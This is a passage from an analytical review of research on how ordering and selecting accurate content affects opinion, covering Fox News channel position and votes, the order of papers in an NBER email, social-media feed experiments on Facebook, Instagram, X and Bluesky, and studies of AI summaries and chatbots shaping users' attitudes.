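Martin and Yurukoglu then compared Fox's position with the results of the 2008 presidential election. The Republican candidate, John McCain, received about 0.27 percentage points more of the vote for every ten positions earlier that Fox appeared. If the extra viewing caused the extra votes, dividing one change by the other gives the effect of a minute of viewing:

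0.27 points ÷ 1.74 minutes ≈ 0.155 points per minute

Their full estimate is almost the same, at 0.152. It falls to 0.12 when they account for how much satellite subscribers in the same area watched Fox, which helps control for local tastes. Their main result uses this lower figure. A typical difference in channel position (one standard deviation) changed viewing by about 2.5 minutes a week and the Republican vote by 0.3 points.

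The two and a half minutes is an average over all households, including many that never watched cable news, so viewing rose by more than that in some of the others. The result would follow if one household in 24 watched an extra hour a week and about 7% of the voters in those households switched to the Republican. Those viewers would probably be people without strong political attachments, since committed conservatives would look for Fox wherever it was.

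The 0.3-point estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from almost zero to about 0.6. When the researchers compared only areas within the same county, which removes more local differences, the effect of viewing was similar in size but no longer statistically significant. They found no clear effect for MSNBC, a rival channel with fewer viewers and, at the time, a milder slant.

The argument also rests on two assumptions. One is that Fox's channel position had nothing to do with local politics. Martin and Yurukoglu found that Fox did not have better positions in areas that had voted or donated more heavily Republican in 1996. They also looked at satellite subscribers, who had the same line-up across the country. Fox's position on the local cable system predicted how much cable subscribers watched it, but not how much their satellite neighbours did. If cable companies had placed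 Fox early where people already liked it, satellite subscribers in those areas should have watched it more too.

The other assumption is that a channel's position affects votes only through viewing. Microeconomic Insights' *Bias in cable news*, a summary of the research, states that any link between position and votes must come from exposure to what the channels broadcast. This is reasonable, because a channel number doesn't change anyone's politics by itself. It is less certain that only the time spent watching Fox matters. Extra viewing might replace local news or a rival channel, and viewers might pass on what they heard to people who never watch.

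If these assumptions hold, channel order alone changed what people watched, and that exposure changed some votes, even though every channel stayed available. The study did not check whether everything on Fox was accurate, so it is not a clean test of influence through true material alone.

Martin and Yurukoglu's best-known figures come from a different calculation, which used a model of viewing and voting to estimate the Republican share of the vote if cable systems had not carried Fox at all. In this simulation, the share was 0.46 points lower in 2000, 3.59 lower in 2004 and 6.34 lower in 2008. Yurukoglu told the American Economic Association that the effect of eliminating a channel was "larger than we expected".

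Removing a channel is selection, so these figures do not measure the effect of ordering. In the viewing data, carrying Fox added about 22 minutes a week to average viewing, roughly nine times as much as a typical difference in channel position. The simulation also assumes that viewers' ideology shifts slightly each year towards the channels they watch, which lets small effects build up.

### The top paper in a weekly email

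Position in a list affects which academic papers specialists read. The National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), an American research organisation, announces new papers in a weekly email, which went to more than 23,000 subscribers, according to the Stockholm School of Economics. The order of the papers was effectively random. *It's Good to be First* (Feenberg, Ganguli and colleagues, 2015) used this order to measure how position affected what people read and cited.

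In the published version of their study, Feenberg and colleagues report that the paper listed first was about 30% more likely, in relative terms, to be viewed, downloaded and later cited. They think the most likely explanation is that busy readers look only at the first few papers. Further down the list, a lower position reduced views and downloads but not citations. The last paper also did better than its position would suggest, which skimming from the top does not explain.

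Random order matters here because ambitious authors try to reach the top of lists. Haque and Ginsparg (2009) studied the daily announcements of arXiv, an online archive of scientific papers, and found that papers near the top later received more citations. Most of this difference was due to authors deliberately seeking an early position. But papers that landed there by accident also received more citations in the long run, so visibility itself had an effect.

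These studies support the first part of the exposure route, from position to reading. The effect on citations suggests that a paper's place in one email can have lasting consequences, but researchers often cite work they disagree with, so a citation doesn't show that the reader changed their mind. In a column for VoxEU, the NBER researchers suggest randomising the order of such lists. If each subscriber received a different random order, readers would still favour the top, but no single paper would get the whole advantage.

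## Field experiments on social media feeds

Since 2020, researchers have changed the feeds of tens of thousands of people on live platforms and then asked about their politics. Replacing the usual algorithm with a newest-first feed on Facebook and Instagram had no detectable effect on attitudes. Moving hostile political posts down the feed on X warmed people's feelings towards the other party by about 2 degrees on a 100-degree scale. Switching on X's algorithm made some political opinions more conservative, but switching it off did not reverse the change. These results are compatible because the experiments changed different things for people with different starting points.

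These experiments show how ranking affects people on platforms they already use, over days or months instead of a ten-minute search. None of them isolates the effect of ranking true material, because real feeds mix accurate posts with false ones, jokes and insults.

### Newest-first feeds on Facebook and Instagram

*How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment on about 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users during the 2020 US election. From late September to late December, some of these consenting users got a reverse-chronological feed, while the rest kept the usual algorithm. The experiment was part of a joint project between academics and Meta, which owns both platforms. According to *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study* (NYU's Center for Social Media and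 Politics, 2023), Meta could reject a study design only for legal, privacy or logistical reasons, and the academics had the final say over what they wrote.

This was a ranking-only intervention and fairly close to pure reordering, since both platforms' feeds in 2020 consisted mainly of posts from accounts that people had chosen to connect with. But the new order changed which posts participants saw, and they saw fewer posts overall. Participants who kept the algorithm spent 73% more time on the platform each day than the average active US user, while those with the newest-first feed spent 37% more, or about a fifth less time than the algorithm group.

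The table shows how the mix of posts changed. The last column applies the relative change to the average share, so it is approximate.

| Type of post | Platform | Average share of feed | Relative change with newest-first feed | Resulting share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political | Facebook | 13.5% | +15.2% | 15.6% |
| Political | Instagram | 5.3% | +4.8% | 5.6% |
| From untrustworthy sources | Facebook | 2.6% | +68.8% | 4.4% |
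| From untrustworthy sources | Instagram | 1.3% | +22.1% | 1.6% |
| Uncivil | Facebook | 3.2% | −43% | 1.8% |
| Uncivil | Instagram | 1.6% | No decrease | |

Some of the relative changes were large, but most of the feed was not political, untrustworthy or uncivil under either ranking. After three months, Guess and colleagues found no significant difference in affective polarization (dislike of the opposing party's supporters), issue polarization, political knowledge or other key attitudes.

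With 23,000 people, the experiment could rule out an average change of 0.1 standard deviations, but probably not one of 0.02. This is a rough estimate based on a simple comparison between two equal halves of the sample, which has a 95% margin of error of about ±0.026 standard deviations. Adjusting for people's earlier answers would narrow the margin, while survey weights and unequal groups would widen it.

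Other experiments from the same project and election also left attitudes unchanged. Nyhan and colleagues (2023), in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, reduced posts from politically like-minded sources by about a third for 23,377 Facebook users. This had no measurable effect on eight attitudes, including ratings of the candidates and belief in false claims. Removing reshared posts, which changes selection rather than ranking, cut the political news in people's feeds by more than half. Polarization did not change, though participants knew less about the news. Bergeron-Boutin, Nyhan and colleagues (2026), in *Untrustworthy sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020*, report that cutting exposure to untrustworthy sources by about 70% also had no measurable effect, even on people who had previously seen a lot of them.

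Talia Jomini Stroud and Joshua Tucker, who led the academic side of the project, said they did not know why attitudes had stayed the same. They suggested that three months might be too short, that people have other sources of information, or that the platforms had already been around for a long time. The last suggestion matters most for interpreting the experiment, because if an algorithm has its effect in someone's first months on a platform, switching it off years later may not undo that effect.

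### Emergency changes during the experiment

Meta changed Facebook's feed algorithm while Guess and colleagues were testing it. In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) count 63 temporary emergency changes that Meta made to the feed to make untrustworthy news less visible after the election. Because of these changes, which Guess and colleagues did not report, their comparison group used an unusual version of the algorithm for part of the study.

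Bagchi and colleagues analysed separate Meta data and found that untrustworthy outlets' share of news views fell by about 24% in a period overlapping with the experiment. This drop could explain much of the difference in untrustworthy content between the two feeds. If the emergency changes lowered the share of untrustworthy content by 24% throughout the study, the newest-first feed would have contained about 28% more of that content than a normal algorithmic feed, instead of the published 69%. If the changes took effect on election day, the figure would be about 46%. These estimates are rough, partly because the two teams defined untrustworthy sources differently.

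The objection is weaker against the finding on attitudes. The emergency changes removed untrustworthy news from the algorithmic feed, which made the two groups' feeds more different in that respect, yet their attitudes didn't differ. But the changes may also have made the algorithm less polarizing than usual, so leaving it helped less. Outsiders cannot easily settle this, because Meta has not published the timing and exact effects of most of the changes. Bagchi and colleagues also analyzed only Facebook, and the Instagram experiment had the same null result.

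Guess and colleagues had already acknowledged that their results might have differed if they had compared the usual algorithm with something other than a newest-first feed. That caveat does not answer the objection, because the emergency changes affected the usual algorithm. *Reply to González-Bailón and Lazer*, a critique of research conducted jointly with platforms, also objects that none of the project's original publications explicitly mentioned the changes.

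Preregistration could not have prevented this problem, because a platform can change its algorithm at any time. *Platform-Independent Experiments on Social Media* (2025), a commentary by Tucker and Jenny Allen, proposes solving it by running experiments without the platform's cooperation.

### Moving hostile posts up and down

A newest-first feed changes many things at once, so it is an imprecise test of whether ranking affects hostility between parties. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) instead changed where hostile posts appeared in the feed, in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*. They recruited 1,256 Democrats and Republicans in July and August 2024 and ran the experiment on X without the company's help. *Science* published the final version in 2025 as *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds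 alters affective polarization*.

Each participant installed a browser extension that intercepted their feed and sent it to a server, where a language model scored the political posts for eight signs of hostility towards opponents or democratic norms, such as support for partisan violence and opposition to cooperation between the parties. A post with at least four of these signs counted as hostile. During the first three days, when the extension left feeds unchanged, 10.6% of the posts participants saw counted as hostile. The reranking then lasted a week.

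The researchers ran two experiments in parallel, each with its own control group. In one, with 727 people, the extension moved hostile posts down the feed. Participants could still reach these posts by scrolling, so the extension only changed their order. In practice this came close to removal, because the treated group saw 91% fewer hostile posts than the control group.

In the other experiment, with 529 people, the extension added hostile posts, which raised exposure to them by 23%. Piccardi and colleagues could not access all of X's posts, so they inserted posts from other participants' feeds that matched each person's politics. This was selection as well as ranking, because that person might otherwise never have seen some of the posts.

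In the published version, people whose feeds contained fewer hostile posts ended up more than 2 degrees warmer towards the other party on a 0-to-100 scale, and those who saw more became colder by a similar amount. The preprint gives the changes as +2.11 degrees (95% confidence interval 0.15 to 4.06) and −2.48 degrees (−4.79 to −0.17). Both intervals only just exclude zero, but the two experiments had different participants, and combining their results gives a p-value of about 0.003, so it is unlikely that both came about by chance.

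Moving hostile posts down and inserting them had estimated effects of similar size in opposite directions, even though they changed the feeds by different amounts. Moving hostile posts down removed them from about 10% of what people saw, while the insertions added about 2.5%. If both estimates are accurate, adding a hostile post had more than four times the effect of removing one. The inserted posts came from strangers' feeds and may have been more provocative than the ones people usually saw, which could explain the difference. But the estimates are so imprecise that the difference could easily be due to chance.

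Piccardi and colleagues also asked participants about their emotions while they were scrolling. Participants rated themselves about 5 points less angry and 4 points less sad on a 100-point scale when they saw fewer hostile posts, and angrier and sadder when they saw more. The differences did not appear in the final survey, which asked about the previous week. That survey took place the day after the experiment ended, so it cannot show how long the warmer or colder feelings towards the other party lasted.

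About three quarters of participants said the extension had not affected their experience on X. This makes it less likely that they gave the answers they thought the researchers wanted. It also suggests that a platform could rerank posts this way without most users noticing, which is one reason to ask whether even well-meant reranking is manipulation.

### Five other ranking algorithms

A larger trial tested whether similar changes work on other platforms and over a longer period. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) used a browser extension to change Americans' Facebook, Reddit and X feeds between September 2024 and February 2025. Of the 9,386 participants, 2,729 kept the normal rankings. The researchers selected two of the five alternative ranking algorithms themselves and chose the other three through a competition.

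| Algorithm | What it did | Kind of change | Effect on affective polarization, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Moved up posts showing compassion, curiosity or reasoning | Reordering | Not significant |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Also moved down insults, attacks and moral outrage | Reordering | −0.042 |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced political posts with ones that contradict party stereotypes | Selection | Not significant |
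| Diverse Approval | Replaced political posts with ones likely to appeal to both parties | Selection | Not significant |
| Add News | Inserted news from 95 credible outlets, up to 15% of the feed | Selection | −0.044 |

In a combined test of all five algorithms, which Stray and colleagues had planned in advance, affective polarization fell by 0.027 standard deviations and the gap between people's ratings of the two parties narrowed by 1.5 degrees. The gap narrowed both because participants became warmer towards the other party and because they became cooler towards their own. Stray and colleagues describe the result as similar to the 2.1 degrees that Piccardi and colleagues found, but that figure counts only warmth towards the other party, so the two results are less similar than they look.

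The trial gives modest support to the idea that reordering alone can affect how people feel about their opponents. One of the two reordering algorithms had a significant effect and the other did not, but the two results were not significantly different from each other. The trial therefore does not establish that moving outraged posts down matters more than moving constructive ones up.

Some caution is necessary because the researchers found significant effects on three of the ten main outcomes they tested. They detected no change in support for partisan violence or in empathy between the parties. Only 3,739 people answered the last survey, although those who dropped out did not differ significantly from the others. The extension worked only on desktop computers, so participants still saw ordinary feeds on their phones. This probably made the effect smaller than if a platform changed its ranking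 everywhere.

Six months of reranking did not produce a larger effect than one week of reranking on X. This counts against the idea that a feed's small effects add up over time, but the comparison is loose because the algorithms, platforms and measures all differed.

Participants whose feeds were changed reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, mainly because of the algorithms that inserted news or stereotype-challenging posts. They spent 0.37 minutes a day less on Facebook and 0.2 less on Reddit, but 0.32 more on X. A ranking can therefore reduce hostility without causing the drop in use that companies might fear.

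*Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election* (Brady and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial on the social network Bluesky over the eight weeks around the 2024 election. Brady and colleagues randomly assigned 2,000 American partisans to a newest-first feed, a feed designed to maximise engagement or one that gave less weight to politically extreme users. Northwestern University (2026) reports that engagement-based ranking amplified contentious posts, and that the redesigned feed could reduce this without making the platform less enjoyable. Brady and colleagues argue that the amplification gives people a distorted idea of how others normally talk about politics. This is the route by which a ranking changes opinion by changing beliefs about other people.

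In the published peer review file for this trial, two referees commented on the plan in ways that apply to feed experiments more generally. One noted that a previous study with 17,635 participants had found effects on affective polarization of only 0.03 to 0.06 standard deviations, and those were relatively large. The Bluesky trial was designed to detect effects of 0.10 standard deviations. The other referee asked how many posts each algorithm would choose from, since someone who read them all would see the same posts under every ranking. Few people reach the end of a feed, so feed experiments can rarely separate the effect of the order of posts from the effect of which posts people see.

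### Switching X's algorithm on and off

Almost every participant in the Facebook and Instagram experiment already used an algorithmic feed, so the experiment could test only the effect of leaving one. X lets users choose between an algorithmic feed and a newest-first feed of the accounts they follow. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, used this choice to test the effect of switching in both directions. In the summer of 2023, they randomly assigned active American users to one of the two feeds for seven weeks, and 4,965 people completed the final survey. Before the experiment, 76% used the algorithmic feed and 24% used the newest-first one.

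X's algorithmic feed reorders posts from accounts a person follows and adds posts from accounts they don't, so the experiment tested reordering and selection together, using X's own ranking. Some participants let the researchers collect the first 100 posts that each feed would show them.

| Share of the first 100 posts | Newest-first feed | Algorithmic feed |
|---|---|---|
| Any political content | 46.5% | 50.2% |
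| Conservative content | 14.6% | 17.1% |
| Liberal content | 32.0% | 33.0% |
| Posts by news organisations | 26.7% | 11.3% |
| Posts by political activists | 21.5% | 27.3% |
| Posts by entertainment accounts | 42.4% | 51.6% |

The algorithm slightly favoured conservative content, but both feeds still had about twice as much liberal as conservative content. The largest political change was in who was posting, with far fewer news organisations and more activists.

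People who switched to the algorithmic feed nonetheless ended up with more conservative opinions than those who stayed on the newest-first feed. The table shows the differences in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals for switching the algorithm on.

| Outcome | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Gives priority to issues important to Republicans | +4.7 (0.7 to 8.7) | +0.9 |
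| Considers the investigations of Trump unacceptable | +5.5 (0.8 to 10.2) | −1.0 |
| Lacks a positive view of Ukraine's President Zelensky | +7.4 (1.8 to 13.0) | −0.8 |
| Follows a conservative account | +3.7 (0.5 to 7.0) | +0.2 |

The figure for priorities is an average score, not the share of people who changed their minds. Each person scored 0, a third, two thirds or 1, depending on how many of their priorities were issues such as inflation, immigration and crime. The average rose from 0.378 to 0.425, which would happen if about one person in seven moved up by a third of a point. Agenda-setting research would predict this kind of change, although the algorithm also changed which side's posts people saw.

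Seven weeks of a different feed apparently changed what some people thought about current events, but it had no significant effect on partisanship or affective polarization (dislike of the other party) in either direction. The changes were mainly among Republicans and Independents. Democrats' views hardly changed, although the sample was too small to compare the groups reliably.

### Why switching off did not reverse the change

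The asymmetry is unlikely to be an accident of small samples, even though only 1,206 participants had started on the newest-first feed. On an index of all the questions about policy and current events, switching the algorithm on moved people 0.12 standard deviations in the conservative direction. If switching it off had the opposite effect, the index should have fallen by the same amount among the other 3,759 participants, but it rose by 0.02, with a confidence interval of roughly −0.03 to 0.06. If the two effects were in fact equal and opposite, chance would produce a difference this large only about four times in a thousand.

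Gauthier and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to the accounts people follow. The algorithm shows someone a post by a conservative activist, and the person starts to follow that activist. The activist's posts then also appear in the person's newest-first feed. Turning off the algorithm stops its recommendations, but the person still follows the activist.

The researchers tested part of this explanation by examining what each participant's newest-first feed contained after seven weeks. Among people who had started on that feed, the share of posts from conservative accounts was 9 percentage points (60%) higher for those who switched to the algorithm than for those who did not. There had been no such difference before the experiment. Switching back to the newest-first setting would therefore not restore their old feed. The accounts followed by people who switched the algorithm off did not change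 significantly.

This is good evidence that a ranking can have lasting effects on what people see, but weaker evidence that following new accounts caused the change in opinion. The experiment randomly assigned only the feed, which affected both follows and opinions. The share of people following any conservative account rose by 3.7 points, while the share who considered the Trump investigations unacceptable rose by 5.5. New followers alone are therefore unlikely to explain the whole shift, although people who already followed conservative accounts may have followed more of them.

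The asymmetry has other possible explanations. An opinion can outlast the posts that produced it, whether or not the person keeps following the accounts that posted them. The two groups also differed from the start, because X shows the algorithmic feed by default and people have to choose the newest-first one. Those who had chosen it were older, more educated and more likely to use X for news. Adjusting for these differences did not remove the asymmetry, but Gauthier and colleagues accept that unmeasured traits, such as a desire for control, may contribute to it.

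A more direct test would switch the algorithm on and then off again for some people, and compare them with people who never had it. It could also have some participants unfollow the accounts they had added. Without such a test, the most plausible explanation is still that the algorithm's effect persists through the accounts people followed while using it. The evidence that the algorithm led people to follow those accounts is strong, but there is less evidence that the accounts sustained the effect.

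### Why the three experiments disagree less than they seem to

Guess and colleagues tested whether a newest-first feed on Facebook and Instagram reduces polarization, while Piccardi and colleagues tested whether hostile posts increase it. Ranking by date is a poor way to remove hostile posts, so both findings can be correct. An expert commentary from Science Media Centre Spain nevertheless describes the experiment with hostile posts as a direct challenge to the Facebook and Instagram results.

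The two experiments reduced hostile posts by very different amounts. On Facebook, the newest-first feed lowered uncivil posts from 3.2% of the feed to about 1.8%, a drop of 1.4 percentage points. On X, moving hostile posts down lowered their share by nearly 10 points. If feelings change in proportion to exposure, the smaller drop would warm them by about 0.3 degrees, probably too little to detect even with 23,000 people. This estimate is rough because "uncivil" and "hostile" posts are different categories. The newest-first feed also contained more political and untrustworthy content, which could have offset some of the benefit.

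The experiments by Guess and Gauthier and their colleagues both took people off an algorithm they had been using and found no change in their attitudes. In the X experiment, opinions shifted only among people who were moved onto the algorithm, a group that the Facebook and Instagram experiment did not have. That experiment's null result therefore shows that a few months without the algorithm does little to change established users' attitudes, but it does not rule out that the algorithm had already affected them.

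The platforms also differed in how much political content they showed. Political posts made up 13.5% of participants' feeds on Facebook and 5.3% on Instagram. In Gauthier and colleagues' data from X, almost half of the first 100 posts were political. A change in ranking can therefore affect much more political material on X. X had also changed owner less than a year before the experiment, and Gauthier and colleagues acknowledge that their results may depend on the new owner's preferences.

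The size of the effect also depends on which attitude a study measures. People have usually held their party loyalties for years, but their opinion of a new criminal investigation may be only weeks old. On X, the algorithm affected only the newer kind of attitude. Affective polarization did change when researchers targeted hostile posts, but only slightly.

How soon researchers ask may also affect what they find. Tech Policy Press, in *What can we learn from the first studies*, notes that changes to a feed rarely affect general attitudes but often affect answers to questions about specific experiences with content. In the experiment with fewer hostile posts, feelings towards the other party warmed by 3.2 degrees when the question appeared in the feed and by 2.1 degrees in the survey afterwards. Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive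 content on social media*, asked Twitter users about individual posts. Compared with posts from a newest-first feed, posts selected by the engagement-based algorithm tended to make people feel better about their own side and worse about the other. Feelings about a post may fade before a survey months later, so these findings are consistent with the null results from Facebook and Instagram.

### What happens when everyone's feed changes

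All of these experiments changed the feeds of only a small fraction of users. A platform that changed its ranking for everyone would also change what people write. For example, politicians and journalists might write fewer outraged posts if those posts stopped reaching large audiences. Milli and colleagues point out that the Facebook and Instagram experiment could not capture such effects. Stray and colleagues expect these effects to make depolarizing algorithms more effective than their trial suggests, since less polarized users tend to share less polarizing content. That is plausible, but their experiment did not test it.

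*Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (2025) objects more broadly to relying on randomized trials in this field. Such trials work well when one person's outcome does not depend on anyone else's. On social media, people constantly influence each other, so a ranking could change a society in ways that do not appear in a comparison between individuals. This gap is real, but it affects positive results as much as null ones, because a small effect on individuals might grow as people influence each other or shrink as they adjust.

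*Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) models the whole system to estimate what would happen to a political debate if everyone had a newest-first feed. In the model, users see posts only from opinion leaders they have already retweeted, so ranking cannot add anyone new. With newest-first feeds, users engage less overall but spread their attention more evenly among those leaders, instead of concentrating on the ones that similar users prefer, and the debate as a whole becomes less segregated. This is compatible with Gauthier and colleagues' experiment, which found no effect on polarization, because the model measures who pays attention to whom, and that can change without anyone disliking the other party less.

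## AI assistants that choose and order true content

When someone asks whether zoos should exist, a search engine returns a list of articles, while an AI assistant writes a few paragraphs, sometimes with links to sources. In a 2025 experiment with 2,004 people, a one-sided AI summary shifted attitudes by about 0.4 points on a six-point scale, even though the balanced results it summarised were on the same page. Moving the summary from the middle of the page to the top had a smaller effect.

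### From a list to one answer

An assistant with web access usually starts with an ordinary search, then picks points from some of the results, orders them and puts them into words. He, Horne and Nevo (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information*, built a chatbot that worked this way. It could run several searches for one question, each returning up to 25 results, but they told it to answer in under 300 words and cite at least three sources, so most of what the searches returned never reached the user.

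Ranking is only part of how an assistant turns search results into an answer, because the assistant also selects material and writes new text. The order of the search results may affect which sources it uses, but the user doesn't see that order. Leaving out an article is selection. Giving the case against captivity three sentences and the case for conservation half a sentence is emphasis framing, even if every word is accurate.

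Selection matters more in a short answer than on a results page. Suppose an assistant picks three of the ten zoo articles at random. Of the 120 possible sets, 20 come entirely from one side, so one answer in six would be one-sided without anyone intending it. A results page would still list the other articles further down. A user of the assistant can ask a follow-up question, but first has to suspect that something is missing.

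### Featured snippets and answer boxes

Google began placing answer boxes above its search results in 2014. One kind, the featured snippet, shows an extract from a single web page. It is the closest of these formats to ranking, because the search engine only promotes text that already exists.

In *Investigating the Influence of Featured Snippets on User Attitudes*, Bink, Schwarz and colleagues (2023) tested snippets on 182 people with mild views about school uniforms, intellectual property rights or whether obesity is a disease. Each page had ten results that alternated between the two sides. The same four results always took the first four places, and the researchers varied which of them appeared at the top as the snippet.

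Agreement with the claim rose by 0.55 points on a seven-point scale when the snippet supported it and fell by 0.28 points when the snippet opposed it. The gap between the two was 0.83 points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.5 to 1.2 points, based on the published averages. In the experiment by Draws and colleagues, putting all five results for one side on top produced a gap of 0.67 points. Promoting a single result may therefore influence people about as much as sorting the whole page.

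Besides raising a result's position, the snippet displayed a paragraph from its page with the apparent answer in bold. Only 18% of participants clicked on any result, so the snippet was probably the main thing many of them read. The experiment cannot separate the effect of the top position from that of the extra text. It also cannot show how opinions would have changed without a snippet, because every results page had one.

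Participants' reasons changed along with their opinions. Bink and colleagues sorted arguments into seven types, such as moral or economic, and looked at 99 people who had not used their snippet's type of argument before the search. Afterwards, 32% of them used it. The researchers compared this with the 14% expected if all seven types were equally likely, but some types suit a topic better than others, so the true baseline could be higher.

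*The Answer Bot Effect (ABE)*, which is further removed from ranking, reports three experiments with 1,736 Americans, who again chose between Australian politicians they hardly knew. In the first, adding an answer box above search results that already favoured the same candidate raised the vote manipulation power (VMP) only from 44.1% to 48.7%, a difference that could easily be chance. In the second, the results alternated between the candidates, and a biased answer box produced a VMP of 38.6% among 119 people, a shift of about 19 percentage points if half of them preferred the favoured candidate beforehand.

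The text in these boxes favoured one candidate. One box began "Julia Gillard is the better candidate" and went on to criticise her opponent. In the second experiment, votes shifted but participants' ratings of the candidates did not change significantly, so some people may have taken the box as advice on how to vote without forming a new opinion of either candidate.

The third experiment replaced the results page with a simulated voice assistant. One biased answer produced a VMP of 43.8%, and six produced 65.8%. Epstein and colleagues created two versions of each answer by swapping the candidates' names. In one version, Scott Morrison wanted closer ties with the United States and Bill Shorten wanted more trade with Russia and China, while the other version reversed this. The experiment is good evidence that people act on a single spoken answer. But because at most one version of each answer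 could be accurate, it does not show how far an assistant could sway them by choosing among true statements.

Noticing the bias seems to protect people more when they get a single answer than when they see a results page, where people who noticed a slant moved further towards it. When a biased box appeared above balanced results, the VMP was 12.5% among the 23 people who noticed the bias and 44.4% among the others. With the voice assistant, people who noticed the bias shifted much less than those who didn't if they asked four questions, but about as much if they asked six. The groups who noticed were small, so this difference between single answers and ranked lists is tentative.

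### AI summaries of search results

An AI summary combines several sources, which gives its designer much more control over emphasis than a snippet does. In April 2025, Xu, Dash and colleagues showed 2,004 Americans a mock results page about raw milk, water fluoridation, artificial sweeteners or genetically modified food (*AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, 2025). Each page had 12 results in random order, four describing benefits, four describing harms and four neutral. The researchers had GPT-4o summarise the results in about 100 words, emphasising only the benefits or only the harms, and placed the summary at the top or in the middle of the page. A control group saw no summary.

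The table shows the differences in points on six-point scales. A positive number means a shift in the direction of the benefits.

| Outcome and comparison | Summary of benefits | Summary of harms |
|---|---|---|
| Attitude, summary compared with none | +0.38 | −0.40 |
| Attitude, top compared with middle | +0.15 (not significant) | −0.26 |
| Intention to use the product, summary compared with none | +0.15 (not significant) | −0.35 |
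| Policy views, summary compared with none | +0.06 (not significant) | −0.34 |

The summaries repeated only what was already in the results, so the control group had access to the same information. This makes the experiment a fairly direct test of selective emphasis. The comparison between summaries at the top and in the middle of the page is the part closest to ranking. Averaged over benefits and harms, the figures imply that a summary shifted attitudes by about 0.49 points at the top and 0.29 in the middle. Moving the summary down the page therefore removed about two fifths of its effect on attitudes, but it had no significant effect on intentions or policy views.

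The experiment is a limited guide to real searches because participants could not click on the results to check the summary against a full article. Some pages also contained false claims, which the researchers corrected afterwards, so the experiment does not fully isolate the effect of emphasising true material. The summaries of benefits had more influence on people who said they knew little about the subject, a pattern that also appears in the search experiments. But participants rated their knowledge after seeing the page, which may have affected their ratings.

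Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *First Impressions*, tested order more directly by showing everyone the same kinds of material. Their 278 participants considered buying four products for a friend, including a camera and a dog leash. They read each product's description and then, in random order, an AI summary of customer reviews and four of those reviews, rating the product after each step.

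The AI summary moved attitudes about 0.9 points in its own direction on a five-point scale when it came before the reviews, but only about 0.4 points when it came after them. The reviews had roughly the same influence in either position. This looks like an order effect, but the researchers measured the change immediately after each source, and the summary's early advantage may not have lasted until the final rating, because people moved strongly towards the reviews when the reviews came second and contradicted the summary. The early advantage would matter more on a real site, where many shoppers may never get to the reviews.

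Participants also underestimated the summaries' influence. They ranked the summary as more helpful than the reviews in 16% of cases, but it had moved their ratings more than the reviews had in about 28%. The evidence concerns shopping, and the researchers reversed the summaries' verdicts by hand to create positive and negative versions, so some summaries did not match the real reviews. But if people misjudge the influence of product summaries, they may also misjudge the influence of political ones, which they would have more reason to care about.

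### Podcasts and chatbots

*From SERPs to Sound* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) compared ranking and synthesis of the same sources in an experiment with 483 Americans on six topics, including abortion, gun control and obesity. About half of the participants began with a list of ten search results, with the two sides either mixed or one entirely above the other. The rest began with an AI-generated podcast about the same results, for which the researchers had told the model to balance the two sides or focus on one.

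Among people who heard the podcast first, the supportive version raised agreement by 0.64 points more than the balanced version on a seven-point scale. The opposing version lowered it by 0.44 points, but not significantly. The biased rankings produced no significant shifts compared with the mixed list, and both estimates were in the direction opposite to the rankings' bias. Each combination of format and viewpoint had only about 80 people, and the supportive podcast's result only just reached significance, so the individual figures are unreliable.

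The weak result for ranking may be due to the short AI overview of all ten sources on each results page, which let participants learn about both sides before they opened anything. If that is why the order made no difference, a balanced summary could protect people from a lopsided ranking, just as a one-sided summary can influence them despite a balanced ranking. The experiment did not test this, because every group saw an overview.

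Chatbots converse with users as well as selecting and framing content. In a study by He and colleagues, one fact-checking bot was limited to left-leaning news outlets and another to right-leaning ones, and each was also told to convey its side's principles. Across two experiments with 705 Americans, the bots changed people's trust in political headlines even when the bot and the user were on opposite sides, and even when the bot's verdict was wrong or inconclusive. Because the researchers changed the sources and the political persona together, the results cannot show how much the choice of sources mattered.

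Other experiments suggest that framing in conversation can shift opinions but often doesn't. *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025) reports significant changes in attitude among 336 people who talked to chatbots that framed an issue in terms of political values. In *Beyond One-Way Influence* (2025), 266 people debated a chatbot that took a position, and their opinions hardly changed. *The AI's Poker Face* (2026) is more relevant to everyday assistants because voice conversations shifted opinions even when the model was not instructed to persuade.

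A chatbot that writes its own arguments has far more freedom than one that only selects existing points. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026), 2,144 people discussed a common misconception with ChatGPT, which was instructed to persuade them truthfully. Agreement with the misconception fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4 from before the conversation to after it, though some of that fall might have happened without the conversation. A strong warning that the model was biased against the participant's party reduced the fall to 0.86 points.

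That experiment used persuasion to correct false beliefs, but persuasion does not depend on accuracy. In a 2026 study by Costello and colleagues, cited by He and colleagues, language models were as effective at increasing belief in conspiracy theories as at reducing it. Requiring an assistant to say only true things would therefore remove some of its power to mislead, but the assistant could still choose what to include and emphasise, which Xu and colleagues tested.

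### The order of points within an answer

These experiments tested the promotion of one result, the presence and position of a summary, and the order of a summary and reviews. None of them shuffled the sentences or citations in an AI answer while keeping the wording fixed, so the idea that the first point in an answer has the most influence is an inference from studies of search results and feeds.

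That inference may be wrong. If someone reads all of a 100-word answer, the order cannot work by changing what they read. Order also made no significant difference to the mock jurors who judged only after reading a whole set of evidence. It could matter more in a long answer that people skim, or in a spoken one that they interrupt. Researchers could easily test this by giving people the same accurate sentences in different orders and recording how far they read.

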